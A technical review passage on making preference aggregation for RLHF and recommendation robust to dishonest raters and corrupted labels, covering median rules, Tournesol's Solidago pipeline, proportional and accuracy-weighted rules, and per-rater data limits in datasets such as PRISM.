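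The geometric median minimizes total distance to the reports, but the coordinate-wise median always comes close. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, proved that the coordinate-wise median's total distance is less than 1.55 times the minimum in any number of dimensions. The best earlier bound was √d times the minimum for d dimensions, or ten times for 100 features. In the plane, the worst-case ratio is exactly √2. Jia then proved that, with three or more raters, no strategyproof rule that treats raters alike has a better worst case than the coordinate-wise median.

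A low total distance doesn't guarantee high social welfare, which depends on the average of the raters' weights. Both medians lie within √(v₁ + … + v_d) of that average, where vⱼ is the variance of the weights on feature j. With a single feature, the two medians are the same, so the geometric median also fails the minority who depend on long explanations in the earlier example.

### Adding pessimism

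No published rule appears to combine a geometric median of raters' rewards with a pessimistic choice of policy. The closest method is in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which combines pessimism with its own robust estimate of the mean. Its setting has m sources of data, of which a fraction α may be corrupt. For each situation and action, the algorithm checks whether at least 2αm + 1 sources have any records. The policy's suboptimality vanishes as the honest sources collect more data. The method deals with corrupt records of observed rewards but doesn't address honest raters who want different things.

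A developer could build the missing rule by replacing the coordinate-wise median in the pessimistic median rule with the geometric median. Each policy's score would be its lowest value under any geometric median consistent with the raters' confidence sets. But the geometric median can magnify estimation errors. For example, four raters with weights (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a geometric median of (0, 0). If the second weights are each misestimated by 0.1, as 0.9 and −0.9 for the first two raters and 1.1 and −1.1 for the other two, the geometric median moves to (1, 0), ten times as far as any one rater's estimate moved.

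Each weight of the coordinate-wise median can move by at most the largest single error, which is 0.1 here. The pessimistic score under the geometric median would have to allow for a shift ten times as large. To keep the shift to 0.1, the developer would have to estimate the second weights ten times as precisely, which takes about 100 times as many comparisons per rater.

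## Tournesol, a deployed system that aggregates separately fitted preferences

Tournesol is an open-source platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos and judge which deserve a wider audience. Like the pessimistic median rule, it fits each rater's preferences separately, then combines the results with a variant of the median. Unlike that rule, it doesn't choose by a worst case, and it recommends videos instead of training a policy. Since September 2023 it has run on a pipeline called Solidago, which formally guarantees a limit on how much any one person can change a score, whatever their motive.

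### Who compares what

A Tournesol rater picks two videos and moves a slider, which has 21 positions from −10 to 10, towards the one they think should be recommended more widely. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) preferred comparisons to rating scales because they feared that raters would overuse the extremes of a scale or mean different things by the same value. Raters can also judge optional criteria such as reliability and clarity, and the pipeline treats each criterion separately. A browser extension, last updated in May 2026, shows the recommendations on YouTube's home page.

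A revision of *Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) reported that the platform had about 137,000 comparisons from 7,000 raters by August 2023. In 2024 it had over 190,000 comparisons from more than 10,000 active raters, covering more than 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per rater. Nineteen comparisons can link at most 20 videos, and the rater's score for each video then rests on about two comparisons.

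Anyone can open an account, so the pipeline must first limit the influence of fake ones. An account with an email address from a trusted domain, such as a university, starts with a trust score of 0.8, and other accounts start at zero. Raters can then vouch for one another. A rater who vouches passes on 80 percent of their trust, divided among the people they vouch for and a fictitious recipient that counts as five people. If a rater with a trust of 0.8 vouches for 95 fake accounts, those accounts directly receive about 0.61 in total, and 995 accounts would receive only 0.64. The fake accounts can vouch for further accounts, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one rater's vouches can add at most four times that rater's trust to the whole network. The pipeline turns trust into voting rights of at most 1 per rater and video, with a limited allowance for people who have little trust.

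### Fitting one rater's scores

In the theory's terms, each video is a separate feature, and a rater's score for a video is that rater's weight on the feature. Most of these weights are missing because raters have scores only for videos they have compared.

Solidago estimates the scores with a generalized Bradley-Terry model. The ordinary model predicts only which option wins, whereas this one also uses how far the rater moved the slider. Divide the slider position by 10, so that it becomes a number r between −1 and 1, and let t be the rater's score for the favoured side's video minus their score for the other. The model gives each position a probability proportional to exp(t × r). The average position is then

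coth(t) − 1/t,

which is 0.31 for a score difference of 1 and 0.67 for a difference of 3.

The fitted scores minimise

Σ [ln(sinh(t)/t) − t × r] + Σ (score)² / (2 × 7²),

where the first sum runs over the rater's comparisons and the second over the videos they compared. The second sum pulls scores towards zero and keeps them finite. If a rater makes a single comparison and puts the slider halfway to one side, the fitted difference is 1.7. If they push it all the way, the difference is 9.9.

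Each score also gets a left and a right uncertainty, which describe how much lower or higher the score could plausibly be. The two can differ a lot. For example, a rater who always pushes the slider all the way towards a video has given good evidence against a low score but hardly any against a score higher than the fitted one.

### Putting raters on a common scale

Two raters with the same opinions can give very different scores if one uses the ends of the slider and the other stays near the middle. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) treat a rater's scores as meaningful only up to a change of zero point and unit. They also prove that rescaling each rater's scores separately doesn't solve the problem when raters score different items, for any reasonable way of combining the results. For example, if someone rates only excellent videos, rescaling would put their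 least favourite at the bottom of the scale.

The Mehestan algorithm adjusts raters' scores using the items they have in common. It first rescales each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of raters, it then compares the gaps between items both have scored. If rater j's gap between two items is twice rater i's, j in effect votes to double i's scale. An average of these votes gives i's scale factor, and a second round of votes determines how far to shift i's scores.

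In an example by Allouah and colleagues, two groups of equal size share the same opinions about four videos but use different scales. Each group scores only three of the videos. The table shows how the algorithm works on this example, assuming there are enough raters to average the votes in the ordinary way.

| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
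| First group, reported | −3 | −2 | 0 | none |
| First group, stretched to 0–1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | none |
| First group, shifted by −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | none |
| Second group, reported | none | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Second group, stretched to 0–1 | none | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Second group, shifted by 1/6 | none | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 |

After stretching, both groups have a gap of 2/3 between videos 2 and 3, so every scale factor is 1 and only the shift matters. After the shift, the groups agree on the two videos they share, and the four final scores have the same proportions as the true ones.

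Under the pessimistic median rule, a lie changes only the liar's own estimate, and the proof that lying doesn't help the liar holds everyone else's weights fixed. Under Mehestan, this step lets a lie rescale other people's scores too. Suppose an honest rater has stretched scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 for videos A, B and C, and ten raters, including this one, have scored A and B with the same gap of 0.5. Another of the ten widens their gap between A and B to 1 by swapping their scores for B and a fourth video, and so votes to double the honest rater's scale. A plain average of the ten votes raises the scale factor to 1.1, and the honest rater's gap between B and C grows from 0.5 to 0.55, although the liar has never scored C.

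Mehestan limits this effect by clipping the votes to a window around their typical value before averaging. The window widens as more raters vote, so with enough raters the result is the ordinary average. At the strictness Allouah and colleagues use in their experiments, the gap in the example would grow only to 0.502.

Solidago first applies a modified Mehestan to at most 100 raters, the most active of those with a trust score of at least 0.1. It then fits everyone else's scale to theirs, so these raters have most of the influence over scales. The modified version also accounts for a rater's uncertainty and uses only pairs of videos that both raters have clearly separated.

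Raters mostly pick good videos to compare, so Solidago next shifts the scores until about 15 percent of them are below zero, the score of a video that nobody has rated. It then divides all scores by a robust measure of their spread, because some of the scaled scores are more than 30 standard deviations from the mean.

### Regularised medians and quantiles

An ordinary median is a poor defence when few people score each item. If only one person has rated a video, their score is the median, however extreme it is. Allouah and colleagues therefore use a quadratically regularised median. For raters with scaled scores xᵢ and voting rights wᵢ, it is the number m that minimises

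m² / (2R) + Σ wᵢ × |m − xᵢ|.

The constant R, which the papers write as L, is 0.1 on Tournesol. Each rater pulls m towards their own score with a force of wᵢ, as in the unit-force picture of the geometric median. The first term pulls m back towards zero with a force of m/R. If every rater has full voting rights and gives a video a score of 2, one rater lifts the result only to 0.1, ten raters lift it to 1, and it takes 20 to reach 2.

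Solidago weakens the pull of raters whose scores are uncertain. It replaces |m − xᵢ| with

√(Δᵢ² + (m − xᵢ)²) − Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the rater's uncertainty on the side facing m. The pull of a rater at distance D from m becomes

wᵢ × D / √(Δᵢ² + D²).

With no uncertainty, this is wᵢ, as before. It falls to 71 percent of wᵢ when the uncertainty equals the distance, 32 percent at three times the distance, and 10 percent at ten times. A rater with unlimited uncertainty has no effect.

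The last change replaces the median with a lower quantile. For a quantile α below one half, Solidago multiplies the pull of raters whose scores are above m by α/(1 − α). According to Tournesol's *Pipeline*, which documents the default settings, α is 0.2, so upward pulls count a quarter as much as downward ones. In a large group, the forces balance when four times as many raters are above m as below it, which is the 20th percentile. (The published formula has the upward and downward factors the wrong way round and would give the 80th.)

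Finally, Solidago converts each result x to 100x/√(1 + x²), which lies between −100 and 100, and Tournesol recommends only videos that reach 20.

### A limit on influence, whatever the motive

Allouah and colleagues call a rule Lipschitz resilient with constant R if removing any one rater changes every item's score by at most R. F malicious raters can shift a score by at most F × R. Solidago's version takes voting rights into account, so a rater with a voting right of 0.3 can shift a score by at most 0.3 × R. The regularised median meets this bound because a rater's pull is at most wᵢ and the force towards zero grows by 1/R for each unit that m moves, so moving m by wᵢ × R is enough to restore the balance when the rater is removed. On Tournesol, two raters can therefore lift a video to at most 0.2, which becomes 19.6 on the displayed scale, just under the threshold for recommendation.

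Strategyproofness and Lipschitz resilience don't imply each other. The coordinate-wise median in a box is strategyproof with exact weights, but a single report can change its result drastically. If 51 raters want a feature high and 50 want it low, one changed report switches the feature from its maximum to its minimum. Lipschitz resilience rules out such jumps in a score, but it doesn't make honest reporting a rater's best choice.

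A short argument that is not in the papers shows that the regularised median is strategyproof in a narrow sense. Suppose that k raters have full voting rights, exact scores and fixed scales. The regularised median then equals the ordinary median of their k scores and k + 1 fixed ballots, at −kR, −(k − 2)R and so on up to kR. Moulin's result on medians with fictitious voters then implies that no rater who wants a video's score to be as close as possible to their own can gain by lying.

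Uncertainty weakens this protection. Suppose the group's score for a video is 0, and a rater's score is 1 with an uncertainty of 3. Their pull is 32 percent of their voting right. If they could report a score of 9 with the same uncertainty, their pull would rise to 95 percent.

Raters also probably care less about a video's exact score than about which videos Tournesol recommends, and space for recommendations is limited. Suppose there is room for only one of two videos, and the system uses the regularised median without uncertainty. Four raters score the first video highly, giving it an aggregate score of 0.4, and five score the second highly, giving it 0.5. If a rater who likes both but prefers the first pretends to dislike the second, the second video's score drops by only 0.2, to 0.3, but the first video is now recommended instead. A small bound on changes in scores therefore implies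 a small gain from lying only if the rater's utility also changes gradually with the scores.

In 2021, Hoang and colleagues considered strategyproofness particularly important for making the data trustworthy, and they described their earlier algorithm as "somewhat strategyproof". Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan as a whole is Lipschitz resilient by giving each of its averages and medians a seventh of the permitted R, but they leave open whether it is strategyproof. Solidago adds several steps to Mehestan, and its designers have not proved that the full pipeline has either property.

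Resilience has a price in participation. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers an opinion that all raters share if every pair of raters has enough items in common and more than

(8/R) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

raters score each item. For the four videos in the table, with R = 0.1, this is 1,280 raters per video. The condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but on Tournesol the average video appears in only about 11 comparisons.

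### Two kinds of caution

The pessimistic median rule and Solidago both adjust for thin data, but in different ways. Suppose three raters each give a video a score of 1, with a possible error of 2 in either direction. A pessimistic median uses the lowest possible score for each rater and gives the video −1. Solidago's regularised median, with the uncertainties included, gives it 0.12. With 300 such raters, the pessimistic result is still −1, but the regularised median rises to 0.94. The regularised median relies on the errors being largely independent, and it would not correct a bias that the raters share.

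The pull towards zero provides some of the protection of pessimism, since a video with few raters can't score high. But it also makes a bad video with few raters look better than it is. If the three raters had given the video −1 instead, the pessimistic median would be −3 and Solidago's would be −0.12. This matters little for recommendations, because a score near zero is well below the threshold, but it would matter more if the system had to choose among several bad options.

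Solidago's low quantile resembles pessimism, but it guards against disagreement among raters instead of sampling error. Suppose 60 percent of a large group give one video a score of 3 and 40 percent give it −1, while everyone gives a second video a score of 1. The first video ranks higher by the median (3 against 1) and by the average (1.4 against 1), but the second ranks higher by the 20th percentile (1 against −1). More data would not change that ranking, even if every score were exact. In effect, a video reaches a given score only if 80 percent of raters score it at least that high. Tournesol's developers chose this rule to favour videos that people of different views consider good, and they accept a loss in average utility when a majority feels strongly.

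### Tests on synthetic and real data

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated raters and 300 items, with true scores drawn from a normal distribution and a random scale for each honest rater. They measured the correlation between the result and the true scores over 20 runs. Mehestan recovered the true scores once raters scored enough of the items, but a median of the raw scores did not, nor did a median of scores stretched to 0–1. When raters had very few items in common, however, the median of stretched scores did better than Mehestan, which had too little data to compare.

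In a second test, honest raters scored about 8 percent of the items, and malicious raters all submitted the same random scores for every item. Mehestan with R = 0.1 withstood them better than Mehestan without a limit, which did poorly because the attackers could distort everyone's scale. Without attackers, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly.

Solidago's developers ran the full pipeline on 30 simulated raters and 50 items, with 100 random seeds. Trustworthy raters had broadly similar preferences, and untrustworthy raters had the opposite preferences. With a small R, the result stayed positively correlated with the truth even when most raters were untrustworthy, because a fifth of the raters had trusted email addresses and trustworthy raters vouched for one another. The simulation assumed that everyone with a trusted address was honest. When most raters were trustworthy, a larger R was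 more accurate. In another simulation, raters tended to compare only videos they liked, and limiting the scaling step too strictly left much of the resulting bias uncorrected.

The attackers in these experiments answer at random or contradict the majority. None of them works out which false answers would produce the recommendations they want, so the experiments test resistance to sabotage and provide little evidence about the incentive to misreport.

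The developers varied the quantile between 0.1 and 0.8 for 484 videos in Tournesol's public dataset, each with at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 raters. Political videos and others on divisive topics such as eating meat were among those whose rank fell most, which fits the purpose of a low quantile. The dataset has no true scores to check the rankings against. Several active raters said that the new pipeline interpreted their answers much better than the old one, but the developers did not survey raters systematically, and they left for future work whether Tournesol changes what people watch.

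## Rules that limit a rater's influence without a median

Solidago and the pessimistic median rule both limit a dishonest rater's influence with some form of median. Other methods cap a group's influence by its size, reduce the weight of raters who prove wrong, or fit a reward while tolerating some false labels. Each method's protection depends on its own assumption about what the raters' answers mean.

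### Capping a group by its size

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, treat raters as voters who rank M possible outputs. The raters who rank output i first form group i, which makes up a share wᵢ of the population. The paper's axiom of population-bounded manipulability limits how often the policy can produce output i after the whole group has agreed on a lie. The probability may be at most

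γ₁ × wᵢ + γ₂,

where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group that includes everyone can then force the policy to produce its favourite every time. As Kim and colleagues point out, the axiom limits over-representation and doesn't remove the incentive to misreport.

Random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and produces that rater's favourite output, meets the axiom with γ₁ = 1. However, pooled comparisons don't determine how many raters rank each output first. Suppose a third of one population ranks three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 1, 3, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. In a second population, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and one third 3, 2, 1. In both populations, two thirds prefer 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, but output 2 is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

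Pooled comparisons do give an upper limit on each share. Everyone in group i prefers output i to every alternative. Let uᵢ be the share of raters who prefer output i to its strongest rival, the alternative that beats it most often. Then wᵢ can't exceed uᵢ. The rule proposed by Kim and colleagues produces output i with probability

uᵢ / (u₁ + … + u_M).

They illustrate the weakness of ordinary RLHF with a population in which 30 percent rank the outputs 1, 2, 3; 45 percent rank them 2, 1, 3; and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. The 45 percent then lie by reporting 2, 3, 1. The table also gives the results of their own rule for the same lie.

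| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who rank it first | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Borda score, honest | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Borda score, after the lie | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Probability under the proportional rule, honest | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the proportional rule, after the lie | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

RLHF on pooled comparisons picks the output with the highest Borda score, so the lie switches the policy from always producing output 1 to always producing output 2. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises the probability of output 2 only from 0.36 to 0.45, the group's true share.

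The proof of the cap is short. A group should keep its favourite at the top, because ranking it lower can only reduce uᵢ. By reordering the other outputs, the group can reduce their limits. But each of the other groups still ranks its own favourite first, so the other limits add up to at least 1 − wᵢ. The probability of output i is therefore at most

uᵢ / (uᵢ + 1 − wᵢ),

which is exactly 0.45 in the example. This never exceeds (1 + wᵢ)/2, so the axiom holds with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2.

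This general cap is weak for small groups. A group with 1 percent of the raters could have its favourite produced up to 50.5 percent of the time. An output can be produced almost that often even if every rater is honest. If there are 100 groups of equal size and the other 99 all rank output 1 second, u₁ is 0.99 and every other limit is 0.01, so the policy produces output 1 half the time.

The axiom also does not account for second choices. In the table's example, the lie moves probability away from output 1, the liars' second choice, and some of it goes to output 3, their last. If the liars value their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, they benefit from the lie only if they value their second choice at less than 0.64.

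Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 comparisons at a time. Lying raised the probability of a group's favourite film by 0.061 on average under RLHF. The gain was 0.012 under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats head to head, and 0.0009 under a version of the proportional rule that multiplies each uᵢ by exp(βuᵢ), with β = 1.

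The protection makes the chosen films less popular with raters. A randomly chosen rater preferred RLHF's film to a random one 78 percent of the time, but preferred the original rule's film (β = 0) only 60 percent of the time. Raising β far enough closes this gap, but it also leaves some groups with almost no representation. The limits were also loose, averaging 0.19 per film, although the true shares of 20 films must average 0.05.

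In a test with a small language model and simulated raters, the model answered questions about its favourite colour. With β = 0, the policy beat the original model in 62 percent of comparisons, compared with 86 percent for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. In their language-model tests, the researchers did not measure how much a rater could gain by lying.

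The rule doesn't require knowing who made each comparison, but it assumes the comparisons are a random sample of the population's views. Someone who supplies a tenth of the data therefore counts as a tenth of the population.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give more influence to raters who turn out to be right. Training runs over T rounds. In each round, N raters see pairs of outputs and report a probability r that the first output in each pair is better. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the model on it, and later learns the true answer p, which is 1 or 0. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and after each round

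new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (r − p)²),

where α is a small step size.

This formula rewards honesty about beliefs. If a rater thinks the first output is better with probability q, the expected squared error of a report r is

(r − q)² + q × (1 − q),

which is lowest at r = q. With q = 0.6, an honest report has an expected error of 0.24, while a report of 1 has 0.40. The exact form of the update matters. Hedge, a standard method in online learning, multiplies the weight by exp(−η × error) instead. With η = 1, a rater who believes 0.9 then maximises their expected weight by reporting about 0.96.

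A longer version of the work, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), proves that the total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most

3 × √(T × ln(N) / 2).

The average excess per round therefore shrinks to zero as T grows, but slowly. With five raters and 20 rounds, the bound is 0.60 per round, which is useless because always reporting 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 takes about 2,900 rounds, or 56 years of weekly updates. The mechanism did much better in a simulation with five raters, where the most accurate rater held over 90 percent of the weight after 500 rounds. In a variant that consults only one rater per round, the best rater's share was still near 80 percent after 2,500 rounds.

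A median can't single out the best rater in this way. If one rater is always right and four always report 0.5, the median has an error of 0.25 in every round, while the best rater has none.

The proof of truthfulness assumes that raters want as much weight as possible over all rounds and don't otherwise care what the model does. A rater who does care has a reason to lie in the last round, when there is no future weight to lose. With five equally weighted raters, a rater who believes 0.6 can report 1 and raise the average by 0.08.

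The proof covers only a rater's own weight, but influence also depends on the rater's share of the total weight. Suppose ten others report 0.9, all weights are equal, and α is 0.4. A rater whose belief is 0.5 can slightly increase their expected share by reporting 0.42, because being accurate gives a rater a larger share when everyone else is wrong.

The choice of motive also explains why Hao and Duan concluded in 2024 that the median is not truthful, which seems to contradict Moulin's result. Their raters want their own report to be the median, so they all try to report the same number. Moulin's voters each want the median to be close to their own ideal.

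The mechanism's main requirement is a true answer to check reports against. In the 2026 paper, workers report whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy, and sensors in the road surface or decoded radio signals later reveal the answer. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. They also prove that the raters' consensus can't replace it, because if the developer estimates the true answers from the reports, raters can gain weight by siding with the majority. Occasional random errors in the check do little harm. If the check is wrong with probability ε, a rater's best report differs from their belief by at most ε.

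Questions of taste have no answer of this kind. The 2024 paper treats customers' experience as the truth, so each report becomes a forecast of what customers will like. Suppose a rater would choose the first output 90 percent of the time but knows that only 30 percent of customers prefer it. Reporting 0.9 gives an expected error of 0.57, while reporting 0.3 gives 0.21, so the rater keeps more influence by hiding their own preference. Hao and Duan rule out this conflict by assuming that raters expect the true answer to follow their own preferences.

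Even when raters are honest, the mechanism shifts nearly all the weight to one rater. That makes sense for traffic reports, but a developer who recruited raters for their differing values would lose most of their input.

The main test on real data also used factual questions. Hao and Duan trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict whether radio channels were busy, using radio receivers' estimates in place of human opinions. Their mechanism scored higher than the median, Hedge and three other methods. The score was the share of test questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, with no deduction for questions on which training made the model worse.

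### Tolerating false labels

Research on corruption-robust RLHF assumes that one true reward exists and that some recorded comparisons are false, for whatever reason. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), an attacker inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a fraction ε of it, changing the labels, the features of the outputs, or both.

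Their method replaces maximum likelihood with a trimmed version that drops the fraction ε of comparisons that fit worst. Suppose there is one feature, and an honest dataset of 100 comparisons favours it 70 times. The maximum likelihood estimate is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If an attacker flips ten of the 70 favourable labels, the estimate falls to 0.41. Trimming ten of the 40 unfavourable labels raises it to 0.69. But trimming also distorts clean data. Without an attack, it would raise the estimate from 0.85 to 1.25.

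The method then builds a confidence set and chooses a policy pessimistically, much as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao do for clean data. The loss from corruption depends on coverage. If the comparisons cover every direction well, the loss grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under weaker conditions, it grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, the values of ε, √ε and ε^(1/4) are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32.

More data can't remove this loss, because the attacker always alters the same fraction. The bounds contain large multipliers. In a single-step problem with ten features and all constants set to one, the √ε bound is 3.2 when 1 percent of the data is corrupt, which is also the highest value any policy could have in the paper's setting. The developer must also supply an estimate of ε. The paper's only experiments are simulations in a grid world.

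*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps every label. It gives each comparison its own offset, which can account for a surprising label, and penalises the total size of the offsets. In ordinary fitting, a comparison's influence on the reward equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer, which can be close to 1. The offsets cap this influence at the penalty rate λ, so a very surprising label has no more influence than a moderately surprising one.

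The theorem guarantees an error of the same order as with clean data, as long as the false labels don't outnumber the reward's parameters. But it uses a penalty so high that every offset is zero, which makes the method the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer using offsets.

The evidence for offsets comes from experiments with lower penalties. In a simulated robot task, the researchers flipped about a quarter of the labels, choosing the most clear-cut pairs. The robot reached 21 percent of the attainable return with offsets and 9 percent without them. On a dataset of real conversations, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 64.1 percent of cases with offsets, compared with 59.9 percent for standard DPO. The method flagged 1.2 percent of the labels in that dataset and 10.8 percent in a dataset of summaries.

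Some of the flagged labels may be sincere. If 90 percent of raters like detailed answers and 10 percent like brief ones, trimming a tenth of the pooled comparisons can remove all of the minority's comparisons. Both methods assume a single true reward, so they cannot distinguish sincere disagreement from deliberate misreporting.

Later work has extended the threat more than it has relaxed this assumption. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) covers training that collects comparisons as it runs, and its bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of flipped labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) defends DPO against an attacker with a fixed budget of flips. It lists Mandal and colleagues among defences against random noise, although their attacker chooses what to alter after seeing the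 data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) allows several reward functions, but each belongs to a separate agent in a game, so the method doesn't have to combine them into one policy.

### Robustness and honesty are separate properties

A rule that withstands corrupted labels can still reward a rater for lying. Suppose that ten raters each answer ten of the 100 comparisons above, and each picks the output with more of the feature seven times. The trimmed estimate is 1.25. If the developer penalises departures from the original model as in the earlier example with one proposal, the policy favours the feature 92 percent of the time. If one rater then falsely changes their three unfavourable answers, the estimate rises to 1.46 and the policy favours the feature 95 percent of the time, which that rater prefers. The method's guarantee still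 holds, because three false labels are well within the budget of ten, but it only keeps the policy close to the best one and does not stop a rater from moving it in a direction they like.

Conversely, a rule can give raters no reason to lie and still be vulnerable to attack. Under a dictatorship with 100 raters, nobody gains by lying, but an attacker who alters the 1 percent of labels that came from the dictator controls the policy completely. Strategyproofness doesn't protect against someone who wants to do damage, because it only deters people who want a better policy for themselves.

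A robustness guarantee holds only when the number of false labels is limited, so it fails if all the raters exaggerate at once, whereas strategyproofness holds whatever the other raters report.

The table compares the pessimistic median with the alternatives.

| Method | Who may misbehave | What it guarantees | Must the data identify raters? | May raters' values differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Any rater acting alone, whatever the others report | A small expected gain from lying, if the policy features fill a box | Yes | Yes |
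| Proportional rule (Kim and colleagues) | All the raters who share a favourite output | A cap on how often the policy produces that output | No | Yes, but only first choices count |
| Accuracy weights (Hao and Duan) | Any rater who wants more weight | Honest reports maximise expected weight, and the average error approaches the best rater's | Yes, across rounds | No, there must be a true answer |
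| Corruption-robust fitting (Mandal and colleagues; Bukharin and colleagues) | Anyone, up to a limited number of false labels | A bounded error in the policy or the reward | No | No, there is one true reward |

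## What language-model preference data would allow

The March 2025 preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues reports no experiments, so the best available test of the pessimistic median rule on language models is to check whether existing datasets contain enough comparisons from each identified rater.

### Comparisons per rater

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The raters wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The rater then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model, scoring the two answers it gave at each turn.

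A larger dataset, Community Alignment, asks raters in five countries to pick the best of four answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the two datasets and gives the medians in the first two rows of the table below. The third row describes Reddit TLDR, in which workers choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Its figures come from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which excludes workers with fewer than 50 comparisons. *LoRe* also uses a reward model whose last layer takes 4,096 input features, and the last column compares each dataset with that number.

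| Dataset | Raters | Conversations per rater | Comparisons per rater | Comparisons as a share of 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 6 | 19 | 0.5% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 26 | 67 | 1.6% |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 | none | about 4,000 | 98% |

An older dataset, HH, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, or almost 1,500 each, but it does not record who made which comparison.

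PRISM took each rater about 70 minutes, including a survey. At that pace, a rater would need about 250 hours to supply as many comparisons as there are features.

### More features than comparisons

The matrix Σ measures how strongly a rater's comparisons test each direction. It is a sum of n terms that each test one direction, so its rank is at most n, and 19 comparisons leave at least 4,077 of the 4,096 directions untested. Using every pair of scored answers in PRISM helps little, because the average rater still tests at most about 27 directions. In either case, Σ has no inverse, and a rater's weights can change along an untested direction without affecting the probability of any recorded answer.

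There is also no finite maximum likelihood estimate. If the comparisons test n independent directions, some reward parameter fits all n answers, whatever they are, and doubling it fits them even better. Only the cap B on the parameter's length keeps the estimate finite. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover implies that even random answers are more likely than not to allow a perfect fit when there are fewer than twice as many comparisons as features.

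Suppose the comparisons test random directions, the answers reveal the tested part of the rater's weights exactly, and the rater's true weight vector has length B. With 19 comparisons, the estimated weight on a typical feature is about 0.001B, and the plausible range extends 0.995B to either side. With 4,000 comparisons, the typical estimate is 0.016B and the range extends 0.023B to either side. The range would still include zero for about 87 percent of the features, even before allowing for noise in the answers.

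Adding a small λ to the diagonal of Σ, as Zhu and colleagues do, makes the matrix invertible, but it also enlarges the radius of the confidence set, and the range in an untested direction remains of order B. Only a strong prior narrows that range, such as an assumption that every rater's weights are close to the group's average. With such a prior, most of what the developer believes about a rater comes from other raters' answers.

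Without such a prior, nearly every rater's confidence set contains weights that give any given change in the policy a negative score. The worst median also gives the change a negative score, while a policy with all features at zero scores zero. If developers measure features relative to the original model, the rule would leave that model almost unchanged.

The features of real answers vary together, so comparisons test some directions, such as length, much better than this calculation assumes. But length is spread across many of the 4,096 features, and the coordinate-wise median requires the weight on each feature separately. The rule can stay neutral even when everyone's data cover the best policy well, as the earlier example of three raters with precisely known sums showed.

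Experiments with separate fits are also discouraging. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) fitted a separate reward model to each of ten PRISM raters, using about 16 of the rater's 20 or so comparisons and testing on the rest. Across three base models, the fitted rewards predicted the rater's choice 49.6 to 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the rater's past choices to the prompt worked better with all three. The reported spread between runs is at most about one percentage point, which is surprisingly small for runs with only about 40 test comparisons.

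### Fewer features through a shared basis

The most promising remedy is to reduce the number of weights per rater. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, learns a small set of shared reward functions, called a basis, and describes each rater by their weights on these functions. Each shared reward function is a linear combination of the 4,096 features. Training fits the basis and all the raters' weights together. For a new rater, the developer keeps the basis fixed and fits only that person's weights.

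LoRe was tested on 1,286 PRISM raters, half of whom helped to train the basis. With fewer than four training comparisons per rater, it predicted 71.0 percent of choices in both halves, while a single pooled reward model predicted 62.5 percent overall. Other methods need similarly little data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that its method beats a standard reward model after five answers from a new user. The accuracy of *P-GenRM* (2026), a generative reward model, rose on one dataset from 59.8 percent with one comparison per user to 72.7 percent with three, and a fourth didn't help.

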